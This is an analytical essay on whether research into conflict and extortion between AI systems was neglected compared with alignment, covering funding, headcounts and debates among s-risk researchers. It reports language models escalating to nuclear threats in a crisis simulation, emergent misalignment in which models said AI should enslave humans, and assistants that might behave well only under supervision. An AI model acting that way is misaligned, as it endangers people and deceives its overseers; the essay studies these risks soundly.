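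Understanding the other side is not always enough to negotiate well either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents quickly formed beliefs about what their negotiating partner valued and acted on those beliefs, but did not reliably get anything in return. Giving an agent accurate information about its partner's priorities often helped the partner instead. Making agents write down before each offer what they would give and ask for did not make the deals more efficient.

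Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated a nuclear crisis in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and at the same time chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games both sides made nuclear threats or displays, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly.

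All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation, to represent accidents, randomly replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with a deadline.

Payne also found that conflict accelerated when both sides considered each other highly credible. This casts some doubt on the hope that AI systems will avoid conflict by making believable commitments. Clifton had already warned that a somewhat better ability to commit could make things worse by encouraging more agents to commit to carrying out threats.

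These games are only weak evidence about aligned systems. The models were playing hostile leaders in a contest that always produced a winner, so their refusal to concede may reflect their assigned role. That is consistent with the argument that loyal systems can fight, but it shows little about how a system would act for a real government that feared war. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

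*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice of eight models in 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and put every prompt to each model five times. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across the models. But all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts. With so much variation between identical runs, 21 games are too few to establish that a model has a settled tendency to escalate. The variation also makes it harder to predict how a rival's system will respond to a threat.

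### If one system dominates

The argument also fails if one developer gains a decisive lead, because it would have no equal to bargain with. Clifton's agenda accepts that a single dominant actor seems safer at first sight, at least once it has become dominant, but notes that scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are most peaceful. A race to become dominant could also cause conflict.

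Developers could instead build one system together. Torges thought this would be better than building separate, compatible systems, because there would be no bargaining between AIs and the developers would find it harder to back out. But they would have to agree on how the shared system should weigh their different goals. He doubted that many would do it. He knew of no case in which rivals had merged their projects to solve this kind of coordination problem, whereas they often agree on common standards.

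In the three-factor framework, the chance that one AI system will dominate belongs under scale rather than neglectedness. The more likely a single dominant system is, the less good conflict research can do, however few people are doing it.

### The "striking coincidence"

The most direct objection to the count is that alignment research produces general methods, which might also prevent conflict. Baumann had argued against this for s-risks as a whole in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. He granted that an aligned AI might be less likely to cause s-risks, but wrote that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce them.

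The first commenter under the post was not convinced, arguing that in computer science it is normal for one tool to serve many purposes. The commenter wrote that Google uses the same algorithms to answer completely unrelated searches, and that a method for sorting numbers will also sort words.

In the comment where he recommended research on bargaining, Gloor agreed that the coincidence was not obviously striking. He thought that anyone who expected most of the harm to come from misaligned AI should work on the top priorities in alignment. But he was worried about near misses, which can happen only if people try to align AI, so he found it very unlikely that alignment work in general would overlap completely with the work that does most to reduce s-risks.

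A third comment accepted that alignment methods are general, since people could in principle use them to give an AI the goal of reducing s-risks. But it said that in practice people will align AI with human values or some economic goal instead, though this is arguably no longer a technical problem. The comment also questioned Gloor's point about near misses, because a completely misaligned AI could cause suffering by accident or fight other AIs, and it wasn't clear whether extra alignment work would make near misses more or less common.

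The first commenter's analogy works well for some causes of conflict. If training unintentionally makes an AI spiteful, the methods for finding and removing other unwanted goals should help. Clifton himself recommends adversarial training and interpretability research against conflict-prone behaviour. The analogy works less well for incompatible commitments. Two people who disagree about what order a list should be in will still disagree if they are given a better sorting algorithm. Similarly, a better method of making AIs loyal does not settle whose idea of fairness two loyal AIs should use.

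Baumann's claim also did not settle who belongs in the count, because alignment work can reduce s-risks a good deal without being the best way to reduce them. A fair count would give partial weight to alignment researchers whose methods apply to conflict, and more to those who study how humans should supervise an AI that negotiates for them. Clifton, for example, suggests a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments overseers should encourage or discourage.

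Interpretability is harder to classify because tools for reading an AI's goals could let two rivals check each other's promises, but could also make threats more believable. It is therefore uncertain how much of an interpretability researcher's work should count towards preventing conflict, or whether some of it should count against it.

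## Whether the gap was expected to last, and whether it did

By 2019, alignment probably had ten to thirty researchers for every one who worked on conflict between AI systems. Baumann had argued a year earlier, in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, that a gap of this kind would last. His argument has four steps:

1. Counting the people who work on a problem today is not enough. If plenty of resources will arrive later, the problem isn't really neglected.
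2. Alignment will attract resources. People will take it up once its importance becomes clearer, and companies will pay for it, because a powerful AI system that doesn't reliably do what its user wants is of little economic use.
3. Precautions against s-risks have no such commercial backing and will probably never become mainstream.
4. Worst-case AI safety will therefore stay far more neglected than alignment. That is bad news, but it also means that one more person can make a particularly big difference.

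Baumann made the commercial part of the second step conditional on AI developing gradually and in many places at once. If a single project suddenly leapt ahead, there would be little time for customers to complain or for companies to respond. He thought gradual, distributed development was likely.

Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to solve only some alignment problems, though. Customers notice when an AI assistant ignores their instructions, but not when it behaves well under supervision and would behave differently if it could escape. Until it escapes, they find it as useful as an assistant that would behave well anyway. Companies may work on that problem out of caution or because governments insist, but their sales don't depend on it. Some of the hardest alignment problems could therefore stay neglected for the same reason as s-risks.

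### Would companies pay to prevent conflict?

Baumann's forecast covered worst-case AI safety as a whole. Its third step is weakest when applied to conflict between AI systems, because companies whose AI agents trade and negotiate lose money when bargaining fails.

Suppose a company's agent conducts 1,000 negotiations a year, and each successful deal creates gains of $10,000 for the two sides to divide. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of negotiating.

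| How the agent negotiates | Deals reached | Company's share | Company gains | Other parties gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 900 | 50% | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Even split, fewer breakdowns | 950 | 50% | $4.75 million | $4.75 million |
| Harder bargaining | 800 | 60% | $4.8 million | $3.2 million |

Halving the number of breakdowns is worth $250,000 a year to the company, so it has a reason to pay for research on how to do that. But it gains slightly more by bargaining harder, even though 150 fewer deals go through and the two sides together are $1.5 million worse off than in the second row. If the other parties' agents also bargain harder, even more negotiations will fail.

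Companies also have less reason to stop their AI systems from making threats than to protect them against threats. A company that gives in to extortion bears the loss itself, so it will want protection. If its own agent extorts others, the loss falls on them, and the company's main reasons to prevent it are the law and its reputation. Even the protection it buys may not prevent suffering. An agent that refuses every demand might deter most threats, but its refusal does nothing for the victims when somebody carries out a threat anyway. A surrogate goal could spare them, but the company has no commercial reason to give its agent one if the victims are neither its customers nor its staff.

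Mistakes in ordinary trade are also easier to learn from and recover from. A company can study thousands of failed negotiations, and courts will enforce the deals that succeed. A war between AI systems acting for rival states might happen only once, with no court to enforce an agreement between them. It therefore seems more reasonable to expect companies to fund research on how AI agents can cooperate in general, and to spend much less on research into extreme threats.

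### How much alignment grew

The part of the forecast about alignment has come true. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted AI safety papers at a set of conferences and found 34 in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences grew a great deal, but safety's share of all accepted papers also rose, from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. The number of AI ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period, while their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

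AI safety staff numbers grew more slowly, from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures come from a head count that covers only organisations known for working on AI safety, so they leave out many of the university and company researchers who write safety papers.

It is less clear that commerce was the cause. In the same head count, the largest employer of technical safety researchers is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with about 50, followed by Anthropic with about 40. These rough estimates fit Baumann's commercial reason no better than his other one, that people would turn to alignment as its importance became clearer.

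### Money for cooperation between AI systems

Research on cooperation between AI systems also received funding, and much sooner than Baumann's argument would suggest. On 4 May 2021, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. It started with a commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. That is about 37 times the middle estimate of spending on conflict research in 2019, although the foundation would spend it over several years.

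The first large grant went to Vincent Conitzer, who had published on bargaining with Oesterheld in 2020. According to its *Announcements*, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to Conitzer's new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research gave another $3 million. The foundation's list of grants dates its own contribution to 2021–2025. If the lab spent the full $3.5 million evenly over those five years, it had $700,000 a year, compared with an estimated $410,000 for the entire field of conflict research in 2019.

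None of this came from the market. Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder of FRI, later co-founded and co-led Macroscopic Ventures. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page lists reducing existential risks from conflict among its aims and CLR among its past grantees. Macroscopic gave away around $30 million in 2025, though this also covered the misuse of AI by malevolent people and the welfare of AI systems. This is consistent with Baumann's prediction, which was only that economic incentives would be missing. But he inferred too quickly that the field would therefore stay neglected, because a few donors can transform a field that has only a handful of researchers.

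Industry became involved later. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when many parties deploy large numbers of AI agents that interact. Its announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, names the partners in its title (ARIA is a British government agency that funds research) and lists Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a supporter. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in another. Such involvement is roughly what one would expect once companies sell agents that have to deal with other companies' agents, but it is weak evidence of commercial demand, since $10 million is a small sum for Google and the money takes the form of research grants.

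The range of people interested in the subject has widened too. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* had more than 40 authors from many institutions, whereas the published work on conflict that EAF listed for 2019 came from two people. But contributors to the report may not work on the subject full-time, and conflict is only one of the three kinds of failure it covers. The others are agents failing to coordinate despite sharing a goal, and agents colluding when people need them to compete.

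Some of this wider interest can be traced to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), so CLR's own staff numbers understate the influence of its ideas. Its *Team* page lists Hammond and Chan as former summer research fellows, from 2021 and 2022. According to the same page, Oesterheld, who worked at CLR from 2016 to 2018, is now assistant director of Conitzer's lab.

It is harder to tell what the money has achieved. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025), which covers its work to the end of 2024, that many of the projects it funded had not finished and that it was too early to draw conclusions about their long-term effects.

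### Research on threats and extortion

Much research on cooperation has little to do with threats, including work on how agents can act as a team or share a resource without exhausting it. The two subjects overlap most in work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that benefit every party. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea, so some of the money for Conitzer's lab probably supports research that is directly relevant to threats.

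One such improvement is a simulated war. Two AI systems make the same demands as before, but agree in advance that if they can't reach a deal, they will simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting. The side that would have won still gets what it wanted, without the destruction. The systems don't have to agree on what is fair, which the two well-meaning AGIs in Kokotajlo's example failed to do.

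The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has few people researching this. As of late 2026, it has nine staff, compared with the 13.7 full-time equivalents it budgeted for in 2021. Six are researchers, of whom four do experiments and two do conceptual work. One of those two is DiGiovanni, who leads the research on safe Pareto improvements. CLR wrote in its summer 2026 update that its "very limited capacity" was holding this research back. It ran a four-week online course in August to find more people and planned to hire some.

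A funding shortfall forced the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) to make its 2023 budget significantly smaller than its 2022 budget. CLR also lost senior staff. A few months after Clifton stepped down, CLR announced in its *Summer Update 2025* that Mia Taylor, the interim research director, was leaving in August to work on other priorities for the long-term future, where Taylor expected to do more good.

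In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also chose to put most of its research effort elsewhere, into experiments with language models that would make sense to people outside the s-risk community. The subjects it considered were how models develop different personas, how they behave in long interactions with one another, including negotiations, and how AI assistants could help with research on strategy. It intended to choose among them by tractability, its team's skills and the opportunities to collaborate with others. Neglectedness was not a criterion, and a subject that interests many other researchers offers more opportunities to collaborate.

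The *Model Persona Research Agenda* of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says that CLR's earlier experiments concentrated on suffering caused by conflict, but that CLR now also considers AI systems that might want to cause suffering for other reasons, which puts more emphasis on traits such as sadism, spite and a readiness to punish. By mid-2026 CLR had decided to narrow the agenda to malevolent personas. Six of its eight summer fellows that year worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader strategy.

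This is only a partial move away from conflict, since a spiteful AI has less reason to accept a peaceful deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has tested whether a model becomes spiteful when trained on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for that research. But in the same review, CLR planned to hire one to three people for experiments on personas and one for strategy, and none specifically for safe Pareto improvements.

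The work on personas also gives a reason to doubt Baumann's third step. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) helped discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it malicious much more widely. In the first experiments, models trained to write insecure code went on to give harmful advice and assert that AI should enslave humans. Some models gave misaligned answers up to half the time, according to the paper's abstract on CLR's research page. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up the work. CLR also led research on inoculation prompting, a remedy that adds an instruction during training explicitly asking for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Anthropic found that this helped.

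At least one precaution against s-risks gained commercial backing, because a company can't easily sell a malicious chatbot. Companies' researchers will work on a danger that already embarrasses their employers, even if the people who first worried about it had much worse outcomes in mind. Companies don't yet have that incentive to work on threats between AI systems more powerful than any that exist today.

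The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) fund's grants followed a similar course. In 2021 it gave the University of Michigan $251,060 for Michael Wellman's research on designing and testing AI agents that bargain, though the fund's managers disagreed about how useful the research would be. It also gave Nisan Stiennon $81,000 to study what it means for two agents to cooperate. Together, these two grants were larger than the fund's entire 2019 round. Between January 2025 and March 2026 the fund made only three grants, worth about $8,000 in total, and only one, for £1,200, supported research on interactions between AI systems. Its grants may have fallen partly because researchers interested in cooperation could now apply to the Cooperative AI Foundation for much larger sums.

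A rough count for 2026 suggests that research on threats has hardly grown since 2019. Besides DiGiovanni, CLR had a summer fellow working on safe Pareto improvements, an outside mentor for that fellow, and an affiliate who studies AI conflict. Counting all four as full-time, which is generous, matches the middle estimate for 2019. With 600 people in technical AI safety, there are 150 for each person researching threats, compared with 28 in 2019.

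That estimate combines two different sorts of count, and it depends heavily on who is included. The 2025 head count lists eight people at Conitzer's lab, and adding them gives 12 researchers and a ratio of 50 to one. Another nine or ten would bring the ratio back to about 28 to one, and the Cooperative AI Foundation could easily be funding that many elsewhere. The gap in research on threats has probably widened, as Baumann expected, but the gap for cooperation and conflict taken together may have stayed much the same.

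AI systems may still use these methods even if the gap grows. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni writes that advanced AI systems will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, since all parties benefit. But AI systems or their developers might first do something that rules these improvements out. CLR therefore plans to ask AI companies to take inexpensive precautions, which makes sense if companies have no commercial reason to take expensive ones.

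### When AI agents do the research

By 2026, researchers at CLR and elsewhere were using AI agents for part of their work, so it became harder to measure either field by counting people. At present, agents probably help alignment research more than research on conflict between AI systems, which would distort a comparison based on head counts. An agent can try many ways of making a model less inclined to flatter its users and measure which works best, but nobody has a similar measure of whether an argument about threats between future AI systems is right.

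DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. They help with some tasks, but their conceptual work is often hard to check quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents triple the output of 600 alignment researchers and increase the output of four conflict researchers by a quarter. The ratio of research output would then be 360 to one, although the ratio of researchers would still be 150 to one.

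The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had anticipated some of this difference. In its plans for 2025, it expected AI companies to keep investing in AI systems that could do research engineering, and thought that assistants for conceptual and strategic research would be more neglected. This applies Baumann's argument to research tools. CLR is now building a benchmark to find out which parts of its work on safe Pareto improvements it can safely hand over to AI systems. The tasks include spotting where a document confuses two concepts, telling serious objections from ones that only sound plausible, and proving mathematical results. Proofs are the easiest of these to check, so the mathematical part of conflict research may benefit from automation first.

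If AI systems also become good at the rest, a charity with six researchers could get far more done without hiring anyone. Its output would depend on how much computing power it could afford and whether it asked the right questions. By Baumann's reasoning about future resources, much of conflict research would then be less neglected than it looks today.

The exceptions are problems that somebody has to solve before such help arrives. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who, to prevent misalignment, strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI could not adopt one. The developers could have avoided this by allowing surrogate goals as an exception when the AI cannot reach a human.

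## Whether neglect was a good reason to choose conflict

Suppose the middle estimate for 2019 is right, and four people worked on conflict between AI systems while 110 worked on alignment. A fifth conflict researcher could still have achieved very little if conflict was unlikely to do much harm or if nobody could yet do anything to prevent it. The number of researchers determines only neglect, one of the three factors in the framework. The other two depend on what people value and on whether useful work was possible.

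### How much worse an s-risk would have to be

Rohin Shah, the founder of the *Alignment Newsletter*, was the outside reviewer who agreed in 2019 that Clifton's agenda focused on neglected problems. In a comment under the Center on Long-Term Risk preface, Shah asked why an AI would cause suffering on a huge scale. He saw no obvious reason for an AI that doesn't care about people to prefer that they suffer rather than not exist, and little reason to expect an AI that was actively immoral. He therefore considered conflict and threats the most plausible routes to an s-risk.

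Shah therefore recommended the agenda only to people who think s-risks matter far more than extinction. He advised others to work on the risk from indifferent AI, which he thought was more likely and more tractable.

An invented example shows how much the values matter. In it, misaligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, conflict between AI systems has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an s-risk, and the s-risk would be V times as bad as extinction. Solving alignment would then do 100/V times as much good as solving conflict. But the alignment field is 28 times as large as the conflict field if only dedicated researchers count, or 8 times as large on the earlier guess about how much outside academics contributed. A newcomer therefore does more good by working on conflict only if V is higher than the figure in the table.

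| How much of the problem doubling the researchers would solve | Conflict field 28 times smaller | Conflict field 8 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| As much as in alignment | 4 | 13 |
| A tenth as much | 36 | 125 |
| A hundredth as much | 357 | 1,250 |

Someone who thinks an s-risk would be 1,000 times as bad as extinction should choose conflict in five of these six cases, while someone who thinks it would be twice as bad should choose it in none. The head count changes the choice only for people whose estimates fall in between. For example, if V is 10 and the two problems are equally tractable, conflict is the better choice at a ratio of 28 but not at a ratio of 8.

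The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) staff were probably near the top of that range. According to its *About us* page, they believe that even large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. People with this view see extinction as less bad than others do, because it would end suffering as well as happiness. CLR's staff therefore hardly needed an argument from neglect to put s-risks first, though they could still use one to choose among ways of reducing them.

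Several readers of the Center on Long-Term Risk preface thought Shah had defined the group of interested people too narrowly. One was the reader who had brought up suffering simulations in an intergalactic civilisation. Shah replied that he had meant the largest s-risks, in which something deliberately produces suffering on a wide scale. The same reader suggested that s-risks might be unusually tractable, because most people mildly prefer a world with less suffering and few would fight to preserve suffering, so a small group that cared strongly might get its way. This seems plausible for suffering that arises from carelessness but less convincing for threats, because whoever makes a threat expects to gain from it and will resist efforts to take that option away.

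Another reply came from the reader who had pointed out that human supervisors need to know when to believe an AI's commitments. This reader thought such questions mattered under a very wide range of moral views, including those that give s-risks little weight. Flo, who had summarised the agenda for the newsletter, also expected research on cooperation to be useful in many scenarios and under most value systems, but worried more about AI systems that meet unfamiliar situations and resist correction. Clifton wrote that he had deliberately chosen research directions that people without a special concern for s-risks would also find valuable.

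Shah accepted part of this. He hadn't meant that the agenda was useful only for s-risks, and he rewrote his comment to say that it might be quite important for research on AI strategy, in which he claimed no expertise. He still recommended other technical work to most people. The two positions are compatible, because a topic that is of some use under every moral view may be the best choice under only one.

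The argument from neglect is also weaker if research on cooperation between AI systems is valuable under most moral views, because many more people then have a reason to take it up. Donors did begin to fund it on a larger scale within two years. The parts of the agenda most likely to stay neglected were those that mattered mainly to people with CLR's values.

### Whether anybody could do much about it

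A problem may be neglected because those who looked at it found nothing useful to do. Gloor, who had called suffering-focused AI safety neglected in 2016, later explained in an essay for alignment researchers why reducing s-risks is hard. Researchers usually start with a problem they can see and ask how to fix it. He and others had instead chosen a type of outcome because it would be terrible by their values, not because it seemed especially likely or easy to prevent, and then looked for ways it might happen.

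Gloor warned that this way of choosing a subject encourages two biases. People who search for reasons to worry tend to find them, and they tend to pick the risks whose importance they have overestimated. Suppose that ten possible disasters are equally serious, and that a researcher's estimate for each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the researcher will pick an overestimated disaster. A neglected subject is particularly prone to this error because few people have checked the estimates, so its neglect is also a reason to trust the case for its importance less.

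Preventing an s-risk also requires unusually distant predictions, first about how people will build transformative AI and then about what those systems will do in a world they have already changed. Gloor thought that forecasting research gave only very fragile grounds for believing that anyone could make such predictions.

He nevertheless considered the problem tractable, because an agent keeps pursuing its goals in very different circumstances. If people can shape the goals and reasoning of the first powerful AI systems, they don't have to predict every situation those systems will face. For example, they could try to keep spite and similar traits out of the systems, or design an AI's goals so that a small mistake can't make it seek suffering.

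This depends on AI systems keeping the goals they start with. Vinding had doubted that systems would do so in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 point-by-point reply to an earlier essay by Gloor. A system capable of pursuing one supreme goal would need many tools and subordinate goals, and Vinding suggested that some of these might eventually displace the supreme goal. If so, shaping the first systems would give people less control over later ones than Gloor hoped.

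Gloor also thought it might be too early for this work. Alignment researchers had found it difficult to do useful work before it became clear that deep learning could lead fairly directly to human-level AI. S-risk researchers might likewise have to wait until they knew what transformative AI would look like, and watch for opportunities in the meantime. On this view, a nearly empty field could have about the right number of people for the time being.

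He thought alignment researchers were best placed to notice when the opportunities arrived. The people who had worked on s-risks so far had taken up the subject because of their moral views, and most had not specialised in how AI systems are built and trained. So he asked alignment researchers to give s-risks some of their attention and not to assume the existing groups were doing all the necessary work. A count of dedicated conflict researchers would miss anyone who followed this advice.

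Gloor's essay covers s-risks from AI in general, and many of the actions he gives as examples have little to do with bargaining. CLR's own reports are better evidence of how tractable conflict turned out to be. In a fundraising appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) reported significant progress in understanding why AI systems might fight and when technical work could help. It had begun to evaluate specific measures, including surrogate goals and ways to prevent commitment races. But it had not shared most of that year's research on conflict with the people it wanted to reach, so outsiders could not easily judge the progress.

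By late 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk was still working out when it would be safe to act. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes research into how its measures might backfire, including how efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements could make AI systems less likely to use them. This caution is sensible, since mistaken work on threats could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The risk of backfiring also affects the argument from neglect, because the usual formula assumes that more work does at least some good.

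Suppose a measure has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equally large harm. Its expected benefit is a fifth (0.6 − 0.4) of what it would be if the measure were certain to help. If alignment research carries no such risk, a 28-fold advantage for work on conflict falls to less than sixfold. If help and harm are equally likely, the advantage disappears, however few people are in the field. Gloor was also unsure whether ordinary alignment work increased or reduced s-risks, so a fair comparison would discount both kinds of work.

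### Whether to work on AI at all

Anyone comparing alignment with conflict assumes that the next person should work on AI. Vinding, who shared Gloor's aim of reducing suffering, thought that altruists had not considered the alternatives to AI work carefully enough.

Vinding's critique divided Gloor's case into eight steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The high probabilities that Vinding attributed to Gloor give 77 per cent for the whole case, while Vinding's own give about 4 in 100 million. A probability of 50 per cent for each step would give 0.4 per cent, and even 75 per cent for each would give only 10 per cent.

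Vinding chose the numbers more or less at random, to show how far apart the two views were. The method also has a known weakness, since anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing the argument for it into enough steps. The numbers applied to a scenario in which a single machine takes over the world and pursues a goal it never gives up. Multi-agent conflict requires several systems of comparable power, which is closer to the future Vinding expected. A low probability of takeover therefore counts against much of the case for alignment but has little bearing on conflict.

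Vinding repeatedly asked how much difference altruists could make when programmers already try hard to make software do what people want. If commercial programmers will solve much of the alignment problem anyway, alignment is less neglected than a count of safety researchers suggests, and the case for working on conflict instead is stronger.

Another of Vinding's objections does apply to conflict. Gloor had listed war between space-faring civilisations among the ways AI might cause astronomical suffering. Vinding replied that humans with advanced tools could also settle space and fight over it, for instance if China and the United States carried their rivalry beyond Earth. He considered this much more likely than settlement by a rogue AI. Clifton's agenda partly answers the objection because it covers humans who rely on powerful AI tools. But if the humans' aims are the main problem, changing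 those aims may help more than studying how AI systems bargain. Vinding favoured promoting concern for suffering and for neglected beings, which would be useful whether or not AI systems ended up in control. He also wanted more research into what to prioritise.

Some of the critique looks weaker now. Vinding doubted that trial-and-error learning would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities, but by 2026 AI agents were doing part of CLR's own research. The point about alternatives doesn't depend on that prediction. Counting the people in two AI fields cannot show that either field is a better choice than moral advocacy, which none of the counts include.

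### Money that waited for people

At the end of 2019, EAF's grant fund held $600,000 that it had been unable to give away, nearly three times what it had granted that year. EAF said this was partly because it had failed to hire a research analyst to work on grants. It made two job offers that year, one for this post and one in operations. One candidate declined, and the other left after a few months. EAF later thought it should have understood the roles better before trying to fill them.

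At EAF's average cost per employee in 2019, $600,000 would have paid for almost eight researchers for a year, twice the middle estimate for the whole field of conflict research. The fund could also support other subjects, however. EAF told donors interested in the fund to give to EAF instead, because the fund could use only a limited amount of additional money.

The situation had hardly changed a year later. In its review of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) put the fund's balance at $576,879. The fund had made about $282,000 in grants during the year, so donations and investment gains must have replaced most of what it spent. CLR had not found open application rounds very valuable. It had also realised that it needed to do more of its own research before it could make many grants, partly to show applicants what kind of bargaining research it wanted.

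A fair number of beginners were interested in the field. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received 67 applications for its first summer fellowship in 2020 and offered places to 11 people, who all accepted. At least four of its hires that year came from the programme. CLR saw a key bottleneck in the next stage, when interested people needed to learn what it already knew, often through individual calls. At the end of 2019 its research team also still had no leader with academic experience. Both difficulties are to be expected in a very small field.

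The funding comparison was misleading for a donor in 2019. On the middle estimate, alignment had 22 times as much money as conflict. But the fund granted only 27 per cent of the roughly $821,000 it had available during the year. If a new dollar had the same 27 per cent chance of reaching a researcher, the 22-fold advantage of giving to conflict would have shrunk to about sixfold. The real chance was probably lower, because the fund already had more money than it could place. EAF invested what it did not expect to need soon and could spend it later, but the money did not make up for a lack of researchers in the meantime.

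Money was already available to support people with the right skills, so neglect was a much better reason to join the field than to donate to it. Someone who could manage grants or train researchers might have added more than another donor or another beginner.

This had changed by late 2020, when the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had reserves for only six and a half months and wanted to raise $550,000. The fund still had plenty of money, but CLR could not use it for its own operations. A shortfall later forced CLR to cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30 per cent, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts. People also remained scarce. CLR had been in touch with more than 150 potential contributors over the previous year and thought that perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable members of its community. A donor who read in 2019 that s-risks were neglected had less reason to give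 than one who read the same claim in the 2023 appeal.

### Who had an interest in the claim

The people who called this work neglected were also asking for money and recruits to do it. The preface to Clifton's agenda, which called s-risks from conflict neglected, was meant to suggest questions to people who might want to work for the Center on Long-Term Risk or apply to its fund. In 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation held more than 80 coaching sessions about careers and priorities, and estimated that the resulting changes of plan were worth at least $400,000 in donations to the foundation. In both 2018 and 2019, it cited neglect as a reason to donate. The Center on Long-Term Risk did the same in its 2023 appeal, calling work on s-risks comparatively neglected within AI safety.

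An argument from neglect was also a convenient way to reach donors with different values, who could accept it without first accepting suffering-focused ethics. In 2019, EAF worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy on guidelines for writing about the long-term future. EAF's version encouraged writers to acknowledge moral uncertainty and to concentrate on practical questions where possible. EAF expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million over two years. The guidelines were also meant to prevent misunderstandings and discourage violence, among other things, but EAF had a financial reason to use arguments that appealed to people outside its own moral tradition. Shah recommended other work to these same people.

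The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) did not always act in its own financial interest. In 2018, it advised undecided donors to give elsewhere, even though it was still trying to raise $400,000 and wanted new donors because a very small number provided 80 per cent of its funding. A year later, it recommended that donors who did not share its views or trust its strategy give to a donor lottery or to other funds.

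The Effective Altruism Foundation also asked for criticism, which readers could send anonymously. When one reader wanted evidence that its research was useful, the foundation said that Daniel's talk had been well received and that an Oxford research institute had cited several of its publications. It added that critics thought its research was presented too broadly and at too much length, and was likely to strike people as absurd. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged that its only systematic reviews of its work were internal, and planned to ask outside experts to assess it. Those experts could judge the quality of the research, but they would not necessarily know how many other people were working on the same problem.

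The best outside support for the claim of neglect comes from Nate Soares, then head of the alignment organisation MIRI. He wrote in a testimonial for the 2023 appeal of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) that nobody else was "even trying to do their job". CLR chose which testimonials to publish, so this is not fully independent evidence, but Soares had no obvious reason to flatter it. He said that CLR had occasionally made small amounts of progress he could recognise, and that he would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he saw as obvious dead ends. He still thought the job was worth attempting and that any progress on such a difficult problem was laudable.
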